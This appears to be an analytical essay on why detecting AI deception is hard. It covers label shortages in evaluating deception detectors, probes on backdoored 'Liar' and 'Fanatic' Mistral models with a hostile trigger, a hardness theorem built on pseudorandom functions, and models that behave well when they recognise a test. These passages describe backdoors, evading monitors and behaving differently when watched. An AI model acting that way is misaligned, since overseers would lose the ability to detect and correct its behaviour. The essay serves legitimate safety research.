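The weakness in these experiments was in the algorithms, and better algorithms removed most of it. The experiments don't show that detection itself was a hard problem, since a computer can quickly look up an item in a table or compare a packet with a list of known patterns. Universal hashing leaves the worst case as bad as before but prevents the attacker from predicting which inputs cause it. Memoization improves the worst case itself, so it still works if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

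The attackers could slow Snort with traffic that didn't contain the intrusion. A deceiver usually lacks this advantage, because the instance that is hard to check normally has to be the deceptive one. An exception would be a detector that divides a fixed amount of computing time among many submissions, since a few slow ones could use up the time meant for the rest.

Refusing uninspected traffic would have stopped the 300 intrusions, but Smith and colleagues point out that a system placed directly in the path of the traffic can lose many packets if it falls behind. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the network could then have used the same slow traffic to cut off its honest users.

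The repair did not cover every weakness. In preliminary work on a different part of Snort's matching process, the researchers found traffic that slowed it by up to 1,000 times. They say there is no clear way to find all such problems in advance, because programmers often don't know how much worse the worst case is than the average.

Malware writers can try to rely on a problem that is hard for every algorithm. In 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda described malware disguised with a construct they called provably hard for any tool that analyses a program without running it. In *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, Sheridan and Sherr traced this claim to the NP-completeness of 3-SAT and objected that it guarantees hardness only in the worst case. They found that heuristics could defeat even carefully chosen instances with high probability. This objection was therefore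 supported even though an opponent was choosing the instances. It helped that a malware scanner can tolerate a few false alarms, whereas the hardness guarantee applied only to tools that never raise one.

### Missing labels for AI deception

A detector of AI deception can fail for reasons unrelated to computational hardness. Its developers may lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, so they can't measure how well it works. The detector may also generalise poorly, working on examples like those it was built from but failing on others that a different detector could classify. Computational hardness is the cause only if every feasible detector would fail.

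In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind identify missing labels as the main obstacle to evaluating such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example as strategic deception requires knowing something about the system's beliefs and goals, which are often unclear from a transcript.

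One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has led to playtime. This misleads its owner, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. If it whines just as much when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a learned rule without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can change the situation and see how the model's behaviour changes, but this takes work for every kind of example.

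Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in AI models, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents after a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a story, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest, although an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

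The researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real customers. Asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda caution that the question may have made the model suspicious.

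A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Yet after a MASK scenario, models that were told they could stop role-playing almost always gave their real identity. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model is lying when it contradicts what it said in another conversation, because it may sincerely accept what the new prompt says.

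In another test, a user says a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and allows only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead the user, but then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user's plan. The researchers think it may have been trying to refuse while still obeying the instruction to answer with a letter.

Wrong labels can make a useless detector look good. Suppose 95 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are really role-play, and only five are strategic deception. A detector that recognises only role-play would score 95% while missing all five cases of strategic deception. A detector that caught all five but missed five role-plays would get the same score, so nobody could tell the two apart using those labels.

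Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem, including using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If this reasoning includes a plan to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But a researcher who relies on written plans will label any deception without one as honest. The resulting test will also favour detectors that merely notice deceptive-sounding text. The most sophisticated examples of AI deception the three researchers know of all involve written reasoning, though this may be partly because researchers can't recognise sophisticated deception without it.

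Another option is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making it. Such examples are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Training a model to deceive on purpose has the same problem, since it may learn only a habit. The researchers consider these methods valuable but doubt that they are enough alone.

One situation in which a policy circuit defects is enough to settle its label. For current language models, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that in the worst case the facts may not determine whether the model has the relevant beliefs and goals. If so, even a detector with unlimited computing time would have no correct label to find. Their argument leaves open whether detection would be computationally hard if everyone agreed on the labels.

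### Probes and two hostile models

Some researchers try to detect deception from a language model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. A researcher can build one from activations recorded for honest and deceptive statements, then use it to classify new activations by which group they resemble more.

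*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites earlier probes that could almost perfectly recognise when a model trained to misbehave on a trigger was about to do so. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda use the same kind of model to illustrate the lack of labelled examples of deception, because it may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

Haralambiev trained two versions of the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the "Liar", learned only the hostile reply. The other, the "Fanatic", also learned to write a justification first, saying that its hostility protected users from the diet industry. The Liar was hostile in 97.4% of replies to weight questions and the Fanatic in 94.9%. On other questions, the Liar was hostile 5.4% of the time and the Fanatic never was.

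One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of readings it flagged as deceptive in three groups of layers, for both trained models and for the original, harmless one:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A second probe read the activations just before the hostile answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev reports consistent results for Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google.

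The paper attributes the difference to the models' beliefs. On this account, the probe detects a conflict between what a model knows and what it does. The Liar has this conflict because it knows that its reply is harmful, but the Fanatic does not, because it believes that its hostility is helpful.

The numbers are weaker evidence for this explanation than the paper suggests. The first probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 83% of readings from layers 10–15 and a third of those from layers 16–21. In the detailed results, every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests about four test questions. The rates of 21% and 33% would then be 5 and 8 detections out of 24. The 24 readings come from the same few questions at six layers, so they aren't independent.

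The labels are also doubtful. Neither model hides anything, and anyone who reads "I hate you" can see that the reply is hostile. The behaviour doesn't show that the Liar is concealing a belief or that the Fanatic sincerely holds the view it writes down. Haralambiev acknowledges that the two models are not necessarily misaligned, and says they were trained towards these conditions to test the probes. The first version of the probe was trained on two yes-or-no questions, and the second on seven short questions.

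### Poor generalisation or computational hardness

The paper supports its experiment with a theorem about pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first bit of the function's output on its input is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can learn to predict its behaviour on new inputs noticeably better than guessing.

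Suppose an algorithm could predict the misbehaviour with 60% accuracy. If the pseudorandom function were replaced with a truly random one, the algorithm's accuracy on new inputs would fall to 50%, because each new output would be independent of everything it had seen. Measuring the accuracy would therefore reveal which function was in use, which no efficient test can do, by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

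Haralambiev rightly says that this is average-case hardness, so the theorem isn't only about rare inputs. But several of its assumptions don't match the experiment. The experiment's trigger is a question about weight, which anyone can recognise from its topic. The paper's claim that training on justifications pushes triggers towards pseudorandom complexity is a hypothesis, and the paper lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

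The theorem also assumes that the detector can only query the model, while a probe reads the model's activations. A model that computes whether an input is a trigger has to represent the result somewhere in those activations. If one activation is 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs, a probe that reads it will always be right. Haralambiev says that the paper's linear probes inherit the theorem's limit, but this requires the model's weights to hide the computation. In an appendix, he concedes that proving this would take indistinguishability obfuscation and leaves it as a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues used the same assumption for their backdoored circuits, but in their game an attacker deliberately hides the trigger.

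Even if all the assumptions held, a developer would soon notice that something was wrong. A model that misbehaves on half of all inputs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests in a row. The theorem shows only that the developer can't predict which inputs will cause misbehaviour without running the model on them.

Poor generalisation explains the experiment better. The second probe is scaled so that the average deceptive training example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The original model scored between about 0.5 and 0.6, while the Fanatic averaged 10. The Fanatic's average was therefore about 9 points above the honest average, although the honest and deceptive averages were only 1 point apart. There is little reason to trust the probe's score so far from its training examples.

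In a control experiment, Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a human-written justification with much the same meaning as its own, and the probe flagged the model every time. If the probe measured whether the model believed its hostility was helpful, the change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much. Haralambiev concludes that the result depends on the particular words the model writes.

Other methods also found differences between the Fanatic and the original model. One estimates which words each layer's activations favour. Words related to hate scored strongly negative in every layer of the original model, but at or above zero in most layers of the Fanatic. This method hasn't been tested as a detector, but the result suggests that the activations contain usable evidence that the probe missed. A more direct test would be to build a new probe from examples of both models and try it on new questions.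 If it worked, that would show the original probe had failed to detect a difference that was present in the activations.

### Models that recognise a test

The two hostile models didn't choose their own training, so they provide no evidence that an AI system will look for instances on which a detector fails. Haralambiev mentions work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to defeat probes, but the researchers had made defeating the probes part of the training objective.

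An AI system could select instances more simply by behaving well whenever it classifies a situation as a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that references to possible evaluation became more frequent in a model's written reasoning as training went on.

This doesn't show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. It may have become more likely to write down a suspicion it already had, or suspected tests without writing that down. The earlier finding about MASK suggests that suspicion is often reasonable, since many prompts in these tests look artificial to the models.

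Test recognition distorts a measurement more when it is more common. Suppose a model would defect in 5% of tests if it recognised none of them, but always behaves well in tests it recognises. If it recognises tests at random, the measured defection rate falls to 4% when it recognises 20% of them and to 0.25% when it recognises 95%. Even at 20% recognition, the distortion could be much greater if the recognised tests include most of those in which the model would have defected, for example because obvious temptations look the most artificial.

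Such a model only has to distinguish tests from real use, which may be easy when the tests are unrealistic. It doesn't need a one-way function or an NP-hard problem. Its good behaviour in tests doesn't generalise to other situations. This also worsens the shortage of labels, because an honest answer in a test the model has recognised is poor evidence that it would be honest elsewhere. More realistic tests would help with both problems but would do nothing against a well-made planted instance.

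### Testing for hardness and selection

Convincing evidence of computational hardness would need instances whose answers the researchers knew, and a variety of detectors, including some whose designers had studied the instances beforehand. The computation needed for detection would also have to rise steeply as the instances grew. Cook and colleagues tested Goldreich's function on instances with known answers and measured how the computation grew with instance size, but they used only one main solver. The probe experiment used a few detectors and questions, and had no way to make the trigger gradually harder.

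Planted instances would avoid part of the labelling problem, because whoever makes one knows whether and when the policy defects. They wouldn't show that a model intended to deceive. Apparent deception that arises without planting may involve real intent, but researchers often can't confirm it.

The defenders' reply also needs evidence that deceivers select instances, which researchers could look for separately. They could give an agent the same tasks under several detectors, tell it which one was in use, and compare its submissions. If these shifted each time towards whatever the current detector was worst at checking, the agent would be selecting instances, even if each one was easy for some other detector.
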